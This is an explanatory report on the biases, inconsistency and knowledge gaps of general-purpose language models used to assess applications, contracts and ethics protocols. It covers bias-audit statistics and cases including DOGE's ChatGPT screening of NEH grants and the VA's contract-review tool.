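# Biases and blind spots of general-purpose language models used for ethical and institutional assessments

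## How a language model is used as an assessor

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. The best known, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are general-purpose models, trained on broad text and not built for any one profession or institution. Institutions now use these models to judge job applications, research protocols, grant proposals, benefit claims and other files. A model used this way is called an assessor model. It scores, ranks, approves or rejects cases under the institution's criteria. Whether its verdicts can be trusted depends on whether it has the knowledge the case requires and whether irrelevant details can change the result.

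How common this has become depends on what one counts. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, all 22,977 papers that went to full review received a clearly labelled AI review, and the system wrote them all in less than a day, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) reports that 36.3% of 1,725 survey respondents used AI for human-resources work at least weekly, while 26.2% never did. In a random sample of US federal judges, more than 60% of those who replied had used generative AI in their judicial work, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), though only 112 of the 502 judges replied (LawNext, *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*, 2026). The figures for recruiters and judges do not separate judging a file from drafting a letter about it, so they probably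 overstate how many people use a model as an assessor.

### From criteria to signature

About 3,000 students applied to Purdue University's Summer Undergraduate Research Fellowship for 2026. Fixed eligibility rules, such as a minimum grade average and a statement of purpose of at least 450 words, cut the pool to about 1,200. In earlier years, the programme recruited and trained human graders to read the remaining applications. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how language models were used in place of those graders.

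The staff wrote a scoring rubric with six headings, such as initiative and problem solving, each worth 0 to 3 points, for a maximum of 18. They put the full rubric in the prompt (the text sent to the model), followed by the applicant's statement. They asked the model to score each heading and explain the score, giving both good and bad points and quoting the statement in support. They also gave it about three statements each from the strong, middling and weak ranges, already scored by the programme coordinator, to show how strictly to score.

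OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored all the statements overnight, at roughly 14 seconds each and $25 in total. The coordinator then spent about four hours working down the list from the highest total score, checking the quoted passages against the scores and flagging the strong candidates.

Four hours spread over 1,200 applicants is 12 seconds each, too little to read a statement of 500 to 2,000 words. The quotations were meant to make full rereading unnecessary. A person made every selection decision, as Aggarwal and colleagues stress, but the model's score determined whose file that person saw first. Human involvement may be even more limited elsewhere. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concludes in *Recruitment rewired* that many employers with automated recruitment probably rely on some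 decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

Purdue asked for scores, but an institution can ask for other forms of output. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested six of them on 210 résumés and four models: a yes or no, a grade on an ordered scale, a number, a separate finding on each qualification, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of several. Numbers generally tracked real differences in qualifications better than pass/fail verdicts did. Roy and colleagues also point out that the institution has to tell a screener the limits of its authority. Deciding that an unusual career satisfies a requirement is interpretation, but only particular people have the power to waive the requirement, and the institution has to specify who they are.

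### What the model has learned before the file arrives

Developers make a general-purpose model in two broad stages. First, they adjust its billions of internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in web pages, books and computer code. The resulting base model can continue many kinds of text, such as a research protocol or a recipe, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. In the second stage, called post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and reward some of its answers over others, until it follows instructions and keeps to norms they have chosen, including care around subjects such as race and sex.

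Neither stage teaches the model how Purdue's fellowship office works, or what a particular hospital's ethics board will accept. The training text may well include an institution's public rules, perhaps in an old version, among those of thousands of others. It is unlikely to include internal memos, and it cannot include a committee's unwritten habits.

The institution therefore has to supply its own rules. Northeastern University's *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* gives researchers a Claude prompt to use before they submit a study to the university's institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves research on people. The prompt asks for a preliminary review and links to the university's manual and guidance. *Chat-IRB?* proposes additional training on the literature about IRBs and on an institution's own data. This would produce a specialised model, meaning one trained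 on, or connected to, the texts of one profession or institution.

### Four different faults

A bad verdict can come from the model's knowledge, how it responds to the file, chance, or the institution's own criteria. Distinguishing these causes is useful because fixing one does little to fix the others.

The simplest blind spot is missing knowledge. If a researcher leaves Northeastern's manual out of the prompt, the model may be unable to notice that a consent form breaks a rule found only in that manual.

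Bias is a systematic shift in decisions caused by a feature of the file. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) added male or female details to 2,484 anonymous résumés without changing the work history, education or skills. They asked five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) to estimate a salary for each version. Every model gave the male versions a higher salary on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Besides names and pronouns, the versions differed in stereotyped adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, which accounted for some of the gap.

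Inconsistency means giving different verdicts on the same case when it is run again or asked about in another way. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an earlier study of six models that recommended clinical actions. In that study, between 2.5% and 23.7% of repeated runs with the same prompt disagreed, depending on the model. Results also vary between models. When Purdue scored the same statements with three OpenAI models, the highest and lowest totals differed by about 2 points or less for strong statements, but by 4 points or more for weak ones.

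The institution is responsible for the remaining fault, a poor definition of what is to be judged. Graders using Purdue's 2024 rubric were to credit initiative "within the constraints of their academic setting", and could count a self-driven project at a small college as excellent. Staff rewrote the rubric because the model handled phrases like "contagious enthusiasm" badly and observable behaviour much better. In doing so, they dropped the allowance for circumstances, and top marks for initiative now go to applicants who look for opportunities outside their home institution. A model could apply that rule correctly to every applicant and still mark down a student who had to stay near home to work.

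A shift can be a bias, in the sense used here, without being unfair. Sometimes the feature that causes the shift ought to matter. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested whether a patient's gender changed the urgency level that models assigned in an emergency department, and it excluded pregnancy-related and other sex-linked cases, where changing the gender would be medically relevant. People can also agree on a measurement but disagree about how to interpret it. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarises research in which 11 models rated women and racial minorities slightly higher than White men with identical applications. One reader may see this as a counterweight to human discrimination, and another as a new form of it. The researchers warn against treating the result as a "fairness fix" and suggest that post-training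 may have overcorrected.

In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, divide an audit into three questions: whether a given detail about an applicant changes the score, whether it moves anyone across the shortlist cutoff, and whether the changes burden one group in particular or just shift everyone's scores.

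### The matched-application test

The usual way to find such shifts is the correspondence audit, a method from labour economics. Economists send employers fictitious applications that match in everything relevant but differ in a signal such as the applicant's name, then compare the replies. The method suits language models because the same model can judge each version of a file with no memory of the other. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for 6,006 real job postings. The profiles in each pair have the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one has a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name.

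Suppose an institution has a model judge two versions of each of 1,000 files, version A and version B, which differ only in one irrelevant detail. The results might look like this.

| | B approved | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A approved | 480 | 40 |
| A rejected | 20 | 460 |

The model approves 520 of 1,000 files as version A and 500 as version B, a gap of 2 percentage points. But the outcome differs between versions for 60 files, or 6%. The gap is smaller because the model approves 40 files only as version A and 20 only as version B, so 20 changes in each direction cancel out.

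To see whether chance could explain the tilt, one looks only at those 60 files. The other 940 got the same answer twice and say nothing about direction. If the detail did not matter, each flip would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin, and the split should be near 30 to 30. McNemar's test, made for paired data of this kind, measures the departure from an even split:

(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400 / 60 ≈ 6.67

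Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in a hundred tests (p ≈ 0.01), so the institution has fair evidence that the detail favours version A.

The same 2-point gap between the groups can rest on much weaker evidence. With 150 flips one way and 130 the other, the test gives 400/280, or about 1.43 (p ≈ 0.23), which is not statistically significant. With 30 flips each way there is no gap, so an auditor who reports only the gap would miss the 60 applicants whose results changed when an irrelevant detail did.

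Both patterns appear in real audits. In the emergency-department study, Young and Matthews found that changing the patient's gender altered the urgency level in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on which of five models they used. Nemotron-3-Super had the highest rate, but it gave the less urgent level to the female and male versions almost equally often. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the less urgent level to the female version about twice as often as to the male version.

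Some of the 60 flips might have happened even without the changed detail. Models usually pick their words partly at random, and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) points out that even a "temperature" of zero, the setting meant to remove this randomness, does not guarantee identical answers. So the institution should also run the 1,000 unchanged files twice. If 50 answers flip between those two runs, most of the 6% is noise, but if only 4 flip, nearly all of it comes from the detail. Gemini-3-Flash, one of the triage models, was close to the second case, with 11.7% of its answers changing with the patient's gender and 0.4% changing when the researchers repeated the same question.

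Random flips should fall about evenly in both directions, so they do not by themselves produce a split of 40 to 20. They do inflate the flip rate and make a real bias toward one direction harder to detect. Running versions A and B in mixed order also helps, because otherwise an unannounced update to the model halfway through could be mistaken for an effect of the detail.

A stricter comparison measures whether a demographic detail affects the model's answer more than a change of wording does. *Compared to What?* (2026) used this comparison on 70 decision scenarios that stated a person's age, race or gender. With Llama 3.1, none of the 14 demographic contrasts had an effect distinguishable from that of an equally large paraphrase. Demographics may still have had an effect, but the test could not separate it from the model's general sensitivity to wording. The choice of comparison is one of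 several design choices that can change an audit's result.

### People as the baseline

The 2-point gap in the example is about the same size as one that economists have measured in human hiring. In an experiment with more than 83,000 applications, which Keita and colleagues cite, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Human assessors are also inconsistent. Grades vary with the time of day and the grader's fatigue, and ethics reviewers disagree about the same research. A model that is not perfectly consistent may still improve on the people it replaces.

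A language model may also do more damage than a human grader with a bias of the same size. Human graders have different biases, so some of their errors cancel out across a large pool, whereas a single model applies the same bias to every file it scores. Aggarwal and colleagues think the model and its human reviewer should be compared, together, with the earlier all-human process. Purdue has not yet made that comparison. Its staff compared the model's scores with human ones only informally, and they list a fairness audit across groups of applicants as future work.

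## Missing knowledge of the field, the local rules and the case

An assessor model can use only what it learned in training and what the institution gives it. Judging a file well requires knowledge of the profession's rules and facts, how the institution applies its criteria, and the circumstances of the case. Any of these can be missing, and the model will usually still return a verdict.

People tend to notice when they lack information they need. A new caseworker who does not understand a criterion asks a colleague, and one who finds half the pages missing sends the file back. A model that must answer "approve" or "reject" cannot ask a question or return the file unless the institution provides a way to do so. Otherwise, it gives one of the two answers with a plausible reason. When a fact is missing, the model tends to base that reason on what is typical of similar documents, and the result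 reads as smoothly as a reason taken from the file.

### Professional knowledge

General-purpose models are more likely to lack knowledge that few people write about, that changed recently, or that holds in only one place than to lack textbook facts. *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* points out that developers train these models mainly on general internet text, not on specialist medical literature. But textbook facts appear in thousands of documents that anyone can read, and *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* reports that models of this kind do very well on the US medical licensing examination.

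Suppose a model checks whether a teenager could validly sign a clinic's consent form. In England the usual age for consenting to treatment is sixteen, and in most US states it is eighteen. Alabama's was fourteen until October 2025, when a new law raised it to sixteen. A model that learned mostly from older text may accept a fifteen-year-old's signature in Alabama. If nobody tells the model where the clinic is, it will probably apply whichever age is most common in its training text. Neither answer will look doubtful to a reader. The institution can easily fix this by putting the current rule in the prompt, but only if someone realises that the model needs it.

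A harder problem is that a model can have the right information in the prompt and still give the familiar answer. Soffer, Sorin, Nadkarni and colleagues demonstrated this in *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* (npj Digital Medicine, July 2025). They took well-known puzzles and medical-ethics cases, changed the fact on which the usual answer depends, and gave the altered versions to commercial models, including OpenAI's o1.

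One of the puzzles that Soffer and colleagues rewrote was the riddle of the surgeon. In the original, a boy and his father are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate on the boy because "he's my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother, which people miss if they assume that surgeons are men. The rewritten version states outright that the surgeon is the boy's father, so there is nothing to solve. Some models still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother.

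Another was a standard case in medical ethics, in which a child needs a blood transfusion and the parents refuse it on religious grounds. The usual question is when doctors may override the parents. In the altered version, the parents had already agreed to the transfusion, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. If an ethics committee received this advice about a real family, the discussion would be competent but would not apply to that family's case.

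These prompts contained all the necessary information, but the models failed to use it, which also counts as a blind spot. Soffer and colleagues suspect that patterns in the training data are the cause. This is plausible because the original riddle appears all over the internet with the same answer, while versions in which the surgeon is simply the father are rare. Models are more likely to repeat the answer to a famous case the more closely a new case resembles it.

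Soffer and colleagues picked cases likely to expose the fault, so their results show that it can happen but are weak evidence of how often it would happen in a hospital's ordinary files. They also tested o1, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. A newer model may well get the altered riddle right, but people have since discussed that version online too, so the model could have learned its answer the same way it learned the answer to the original. A correct answer would therefore not show that the model can catch an equally small change in a less famous case.

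An institution can get better evidence by taking a case of a common type from its own files, changing the one fact that ought to decide it, and checking that the model's verdict changes. For example, a benefits office that refuses late claims can take one, add a document that legally excuses the delay, and see whether the model still refuses it. The matched-application test does the reverse, changing a detail that should not matter and checking that the verdict stays the same. A model that ignores most of the file could pass every matched-application test, because it would also ignore the applicant's name, and still fail the institution's test.

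A model that reads every fact in an ethics case correctly may still face a conflict between principles, such as a patient's right to choose and a doctor's duty to do good. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations* argues that having broad medical knowledge is not the same as being able to settle such conflicts. Supplying more facts will not resolve them either, so the institution has to say which considerations it puts first.

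### What an institution knows and has not published

A committee's unwritten habits, which no training text contains, include what a criterion has come to mean in practice.

Suppose a funder's guidelines list "lasting public benefit" as a criterion. Its panels may have learned to accept exhibitions and reject websites because several earlier websites closed when their funding ended, but this practice isn't recorded in any published document. A model that reads the guidelines would approve the next website and cite the criterion in support. Anyone who had sat on the panel would see the problem at once, but an outsider would find the verdict convincing.

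A specialised model helps here only to the extent that the institution has records to train it on or connect it to. Staff can also write the working meaning of each criterion into the prompt, or include past decisions as examples, as Purdue's coordinator did with statements that had known scores. Both methods take time and knowledge of how the criterion works. In two US government projects in spring 2025, the people who wrote the prompts had little time and little of this knowledge.

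### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that awards competitive grants to scholars, museums, film-makers and research institutions. Panels of outside experts assess the applications. In early April 2025, the government ended more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. The federal judge Colleen McMahon noted in her ruling on the case that this was the largest mass termination of grants in the agency's history (McMahon (2026), *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*).

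Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office that the Trump administration had set up to cut federal spending, selected the grants. They were looking for grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One of their two methods was a keyword search of the grant descriptions. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a summary by an advocacy group, lists some of the terms: "BIPOC", "Minorities", "Tribal", "Immigrant", "LGBTQ" and "Gay". The staff ran no similar searches for "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual".

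The other method was to use ChatGPT. DOGE staff gave it a short description of each project and asked whether the project related "at all" to DEI. The whole answer had to be under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no and including a brief explanation. Scholarly associations that sued over the terminations obtained internal records, including the prompt, and questioned DOGE staff under oath. They used this material in a motion filed in March 2026, which the American Historical Association describes in *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026).

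That is room for about twenty words. The prompt did not define DEI, and ChatGPT did not receive the full application, the expert panel's assessment or the NEH's reasons for making the award. Because it had to begin with yes or no, it could not answer that the description was too short to tell.

One of the grants was to replace a museum's heating and cooling system. ChatGPT answered yes, on the ground that better conditions for the collection would help give diverse audiences access to it. It also answered yes for a documentary about Jewish women who did slave labour during the Holocaust.

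The museum answer is more clearly the model's mistake. Almost anything a museum does will eventually help some varied group of visitors, but a sensible reader would not call an air-conditioning unit a diversity project. The wording of the question also contributed, since "at all" makes a yes more likely for even the faintest connection.

The documentary is different because a film about Jewish women does concern sex and ethnicity, and the question was only whether it had any relation to DEI. One of the DOGE staff defended the classification under oath for much the same reason, saying that the film amplified the voices of women in a particular culture. A more capable model might therefore have given the same answer, and the official would have been satisfied with it. People who think it absurd to cancel a Holocaust film as a diversity project are objecting to the rule. The staff chose that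 rule and treated a yes as grounds for ending a grant.

In April 2025 the NEH publicly defended the cancellations by saying it was ending awards that conflicted with its priorities, including those on DEI and environmental justice, and others that might not inspire public confidence in how it spent taxpayers' money. A new administration can normally change what an agency funds in future, but the lawsuits concerned grants the agency had already made and how the government chose which ones to end.

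The associations filed one suit and the Authors Guild and individual scholars filed another, and the court joined the two in May 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. A year later McMahon decided both for the plaintiffs without a trial. The terminations were "unlawful, unconstitutional, ultra vires, and without legal effect", according to the ruling as quoted by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the plaintiffs. "Ultra vires" means beyond one's legal powers. McMahon found that the terminations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The judge said DOGE had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics to carry out the terminations, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations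 are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026).

None of these grounds depends on how accurately ChatGPT sorted the grants. If officials may not end grants because they concern particular races or sexes, a model that identifies such grants perfectly only helps officials end more of them unlawfully. Better knowledge of the NEH's work would have saved the grant for the museum's heating system, but the constitutional problem would have remained.

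The ruling may not be final. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, is considering whether the terminations violated equal protection, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center. The plaintiffs also appealed separately over the NEH offices and programmes that the government closed, and ACLS expected the court to hear argument in that appeal on 29 May 2026.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

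The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs about 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for veterans. In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The VA says it has 76,000 contracts. DOGE sent it Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with nearly 15 years of experience but none in health care or government. Lavingia started on 17 March, and by his second day he had used AI to help write the first version of an AI tool to review the contracts.

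ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged, showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, and published its findings in June 2025. The tool had labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", Lavingia's word for contracts the VA could cancel. In a companion article, ProPublica went through the prompts piece by piece, so readers can trace many of the errors to their causes.

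The script passed only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words, to the model. The opening pages of a government contract hold little more than summary information. The limit puzzled the experts, because OpenAI's models could by then take more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said that the VA had already signed a contract for an older model, and that this was the one available.

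The script first used the model to extract basic facts from each contract, such as its number and total value. The model's output listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Some wrong values came from outdated versions of a contract, and others from an unrelated number on the page. This step didn't require a language model, since public databases such as USASpending already held the correct figures. Lavingia acknowledged the errors and said that VA staff later corrected them.

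In the second pass, the script gave the model the same opening pages and had it classify the contract as munchable or not. The main test was whether the contract directly supported patient care. Under Lavingia's instructions, contracts were munchable if they were for services that VA staff could easily take over, for "soft services", or for anything to do with DEI. The instructions mentioned "core medical/benefits" work and necessary consultants without defining either. Lavingia told the model to consider whether a price was reasonable but gave it no information about what the government normally pays. Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw IT contracting at the Treasury Department under President Obama, said this is hard even for a person to work out.

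The missing knowledge caused several kinds of error. For example, the model flagged contracts for internet service at VA offices, describing one as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". That description is accurate, but a hospital cannot run without an internet connection, as anyone who worked in one would know. The instructions did not state how the two facts were related. The opening of the prompt, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, included an exception for "healthcare IT infrastructure directly supporting patient care". But the exception depended on the same undefined word, "directly", so it did not help the model decide whether an office's internet connection qualified.

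The model had the same difficulty with contracts for checking medical records and bills. In a single sentence, it called one of these services "essential" and marked it munchable because it was administrative. It also marked a core part of the VA's purchasing system as munchable. Lavingia had not told the model which contracts federal law requires or which ones the hospitals depend on, and the model probably could not have worked this out from a few opening pages.

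More than 500 contracts went on the list because the model classified the work as something VA staff could do themselves. That depended on how many staff the VA had, their training and the cost of employing more. The VA had a hiring freeze, and officials were aiming to cut about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 jobs. Lavingia, who wrote the criterion, told ProPublica that the aim was not to make the department hire a lot of people, "which currently they can't do because there's a hiring freeze". He therefore knew about the freeze that made the criterion unworkable, but the model did not have that information.

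This criterion would have been doubtful even if the model had known everything about the VA's workforce. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how governments use AI, thought the prompt treated contracts as almost inherently wasteful. Some of the listed services are cheaper to buy from outside, and bringing them in-house could take staff away from patients.

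In the worst of the published errors, the model marked every field for a contract "not found". With no evidence of essential medical work, it defaulted to treating the contract as one for administrative or support services and labelled it "munchable". The contract actually paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients who cannot move themselves. It described the lifts as critical safety devices.

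The model contributed more to this error than to the others. A lack of evidence that a contract is essential is not evidence that it is inessential, and a careful assessor would have asked for the document. Still, the empty fields in the program's data were a sign that something was wrong, and the engineer could have prevented the error with one line of code that set aside any contract with empty fields for a person to read.

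The tool also had too little information to carry out some of its instructions. It flagged very few contracts as DEI, although the administration wanted to end all DEI programmes. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages of a contract would rarely mention DEI. Gaps in knowledge can therefore make a model miss the cases an institution is looking for as well as flag the wrong ones.

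Lavingia revised the instructions after seeing earlier results, but every clarification that ProPublica could link to a past error dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one of these passages probably followed a complaint from someone at DOGE that the tool was "not being aggressive enough". If people correct only the cases a model misses, each revision is likely to make it flag more, including more that it should have left alone. The VA's contract managers could have identified contracts the model had wrongly flagged, if anyone had asked them at that stage.

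### Who cancelled the contracts

The tool produced a list, with the munchable contracts at the top. Lavingia gave it to VA employees and said that no contract ended "without human review". Lavingia also said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says", and put some of the blame on the shortage of time and the tools available.

The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the exercise as a "commonsense precedent" and said that agency employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each decision several times. He also said the department would not cancel work that served veterans, or that it could not do itself, without a plan for replacing it. Using a crude tool to flag contracts for human review is reasonable. With 76,000 contracts and 30 days, reviewers need some way to choose which to read first, and a wrong flag does little damage if a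 knowledgeable reader then removes it.

It is hard to establish whether the reviews worked that way. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica found that at least two dozen of the flagged contracts had already been cancelled. One covered maintenance of a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, and another covered blood sample analysis for a VA research project. These cancellations look like poor choices, but the overlap does not prove that the tool caused them. Officials may have had other reasons, and they did not simply follow the list, since the tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts and the VA cancelled fewer than 600.

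Reviewers may also not have had time to catch mistakes. In an earlier round of cuts, before Lavingia arrived, one employee had only a few hours to justify keeping a contract, and an internal email limited each justification to 255 characters. ProPublica has no direct evidence that the later reviews worked the same way, but if they did, a hospital manager would have had about forty words to supply everything the model did not know. Staff also told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions.

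Members of Congress questioned the use of AI and asked for details of the cancelled contracts. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that the VA's refusal to answer left no confidence that anyone had checked whether the contracts were wasteful. The VA also declined to say whether it would keep using the tool.

A current model would avoid some of these faults, because it could read a whole contract and would probably copy the right value from it more often. It would still have no information about a hiring freeze that nobody mentioned, or about what the VA meant by direct support for patients. Those gaps will matter more if the department uses AI on individual people's claims. In March 2025 a senior VA official wrote to DOGE about using AI and other automation to speed up disability claims, of which the department receives more than 2 million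 a year. A small pilot had processed about 3% of recent claims in less than 30 days. The official wanted to raise that share to 30%, and eventually to all but the most complex claims.

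## Research ethics review: what models catch and miss

Institutional review boards, which approve research on people, spend much of their time checking long documents against long rulebooks. A language model can do this quickly, and because many of the rules are public, it is more likely to have them than the working knowledge that was missing from the VA's contract review. But a board also has to decide whether a study is acceptable. Experienced reviewers can have different concerns about the same proposal, which makes it hard to say when a model's review is right.

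### What a committee decides

*Chat-IRB?* describes a board's task as checking that a study follows the law, that flaws in its design won't expose people to needless harm, and that it is ethically acceptable. The board weighs the risks to participants against the expected benefits and asks whether people can refuse freely. In the UK, the health service's research ethics committees give an opinion on "the proposed participant involvement and whether the research is ethical", according to IRAS's applicant guide, *Ethical review (REC)*.

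US boards first sort studies by risk. Westcliff University's *SOP 8 Exempt and Expedited Reviews* (2023) sets out three routes: exempt, expedited and full review. The choice depends largely on whether a study poses "minimal risk", meaning that harm is no more likely or severe than in daily life or a routine medical or psychological examination. Exempt studies are not subject to the detailed federal regulations, but the board must still confirm that they qualify. One or a few experienced members can approve an expedited study. Middle Georgia State University's *Research Compliance* gives the examples of analysing voice recordings and taking a limited amount of blood from healthy volunteers. Studies with more than minimal risk go to the full board.

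Some of ethics review is rule checking. For example, anyone can read a consent form and see whether it tells participants that they can withdraw. Other questions require judgement, such as whether a patient can really refuse an interview with their own surgeon. The two are often mixed, since applying the "minimal risk" rule can require judging how upsetting a question about childhood abuse would be. Boards apply this rule differently, and *Chat-IRB?* reports that some send a study to the full board when others treat a very similar one as exempt.

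Even the rule checks are not fully reliable. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* tested whether GPT-4.1 could determine from trial consent forms how researchers may reuse the data. The model accessed the forms through document retrieval and got about one answer in five wrong, though it is still useful for finding the relevant passage. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested three AI systems on 32 standard questions about the information sheets in six clinical trial applications. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate than GPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot, so the choice of model matters even for routine checks.

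Assigning a protocol to the wrong review category can do more damage than missing a line in a consent form, because the category determines who reads the file. Morningstar, in a presentation on the work of a US ethics office, proposes having AI scan each protocol and predict its review category, to help staff plan and spot likely full-board studies earlier. A wrong prediction does little harm if a specialist checks the category, but without that check a risky study may never reach the full board.

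### One proposal and twelve reviews

In *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, Walsh and Mustafaraj (2025) gave two ethicists and two general-purpose models the same proposal for a study of "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products on YouTube and TikTok. A research group led by one of the three authors planned to collect videos under hashtags such as #tweenbeauty, transcribe them, and trace how the language had changed since 2020.

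Both ethicists have doctorates in philosophy. The first had worked on the ethics of clinical trials for more than ten years, and the second had served on institutional ethics committees for more than five. Hey and colleagues ran the free versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times each. The ethicists and the models received the full proposal, about 1,700 words, and nearly identical instructions to write a review of 500 to 1,000 words. Two of the researchers then sorted the concerns in all twelve reviews into 15 issues.

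| Issue | First ethicist | Second ethicist | GPT-4o (of 5 runs) | Claude (of 5 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias or noise in the data | Yes | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Vulnerable participants | Yes | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Grounds for not seeking consent | No | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to the community | No | Yes | 3 | 5 |
| Unfair selection of subjects | No | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Openness about methods | No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
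| Platforms' terms of service | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Harm to the researchers | No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental cost of AI | No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Fit between question and methods | Yes | No | 0 | 2 |
| Whether the study has human subjects at all | Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| Data security | No | No | 3 | 4 |
| Plan for sharing the findings | No | No | 3 | 4 |
| Conflict of interest | No | No | 1 | 0 |

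(The paper is inconsistent about the plan for sharing the findings. The counts here come from its text, because they fit the reported average of 7.6 issues per model review and those in its table do not.)

The models did well on the standard concerns. All ten of their reviews covered the three issues that both ethicists raised, as well as the justification for collecting the videos without consent. Several also covered data security, which neither ethicist mentioned. Together, the ten reviews covered 10 of the ethicists' 12 issues, so a researcher would gain something by running more than one model, or the same model more than once.

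All the model reviews missed the same two issues. One was the environmental impact of AI, which many boards would not raise either. The more serious one was whether the study involved human subjects, which the first ethicist asked because the videos were public and the researchers would not contact anyone. This question comes before almost all others because it determines whether the board has to review the study and whose consent would be needed. The university's board approved the proposal as exempt after its staff had checked the precautions.

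The instructions may explain part of this pattern. They listed seven suggested categories, including consent, privacy, vulnerable populations and fair selection of subjects, and most of the issues that a model raised in every run fit one of these. Neither missed issue was on the list. The ethicists had the same list, so the comparison was fair, but the result doesn't show how much the models would have found without it.

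The instructions also asked for a list of concerns, and the models always produced one, with six to nine items and most often eight. Hey and colleagues suspect that the number of concerns reflects the usual length of a chatbot's answer more than anything about the proposal. They point out that a good review of a harmless study might raise no issues. The study used only one proposal, so it can't show whether these models would ever return such a review.

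### What counts as a correct review

The first ethicist named five issues and the second named ten, but only three issues were on both lists. Measured against the second ethicist's list, an average GPT-4o review finds 6.2 of the ten issues, an average Claude review finds 5.6, and the first ethicist finds three. Both models outscore a specialist with more than ten years' experience, which is a good reason to distrust this measure. Measured against the first ethicist's list, GPT-4o finds an average of only 3 of the five issues and Claude only 3.4, and neither ever finds the question about human subjects.

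Combining the two ethicists' lists does not necessarily produce a better one. If the first ethicist is right that the study has no human subjects, the researchers need no one's consent, and the second ethicist's concern about justifying its absence no longer applies. A model that reported both points would match more of the combined list while missing that the first, if correct, resolves the second.

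Experts disagree this much on other ethical questions too. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, twelve physicians each answered about 125 difficult questions of clinical ethics. They agreed with one another 55.9% of the time and with three language models 57.9% of the time. The models agreed with each other 76.8% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because models trained on similar text can share the same mistakes.

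Some disagreement among boards fades as they gain experience. *IRBs inconsistently assess scientific merit* describes how boards facing a new kind of research learn from each other at conferences and by word of mouth, and gradually review it more consistently. A model trained before then would have little to learn from, though a busy board would most like help with new kinds of research.

"Correct" therefore has to mean different things for different parts of a review. For a rule check, it can mean that the consent form lacks a required statement, as the review claimed. For a judgement, several experts should rate each concern without knowing who raised it, and say whether it is real and whether the researchers should change anything in response. Agreement with only one expert is a poor standard. The committee's actual decision could also serve as the standard, but that would measure agreement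 with the committee, including its mistakes.

Comparisons with committees' decisions are also scarce. Hey and colleagues knew what the real board had decided, but they did not ask the models to approve or reject the study. A much larger test, of a system called Mirror, used 100 real applications but compared the models' findings with faults that experts had marked. Neither study shows how often a model would approve what a committee approved.

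### Problems planted in the proposal

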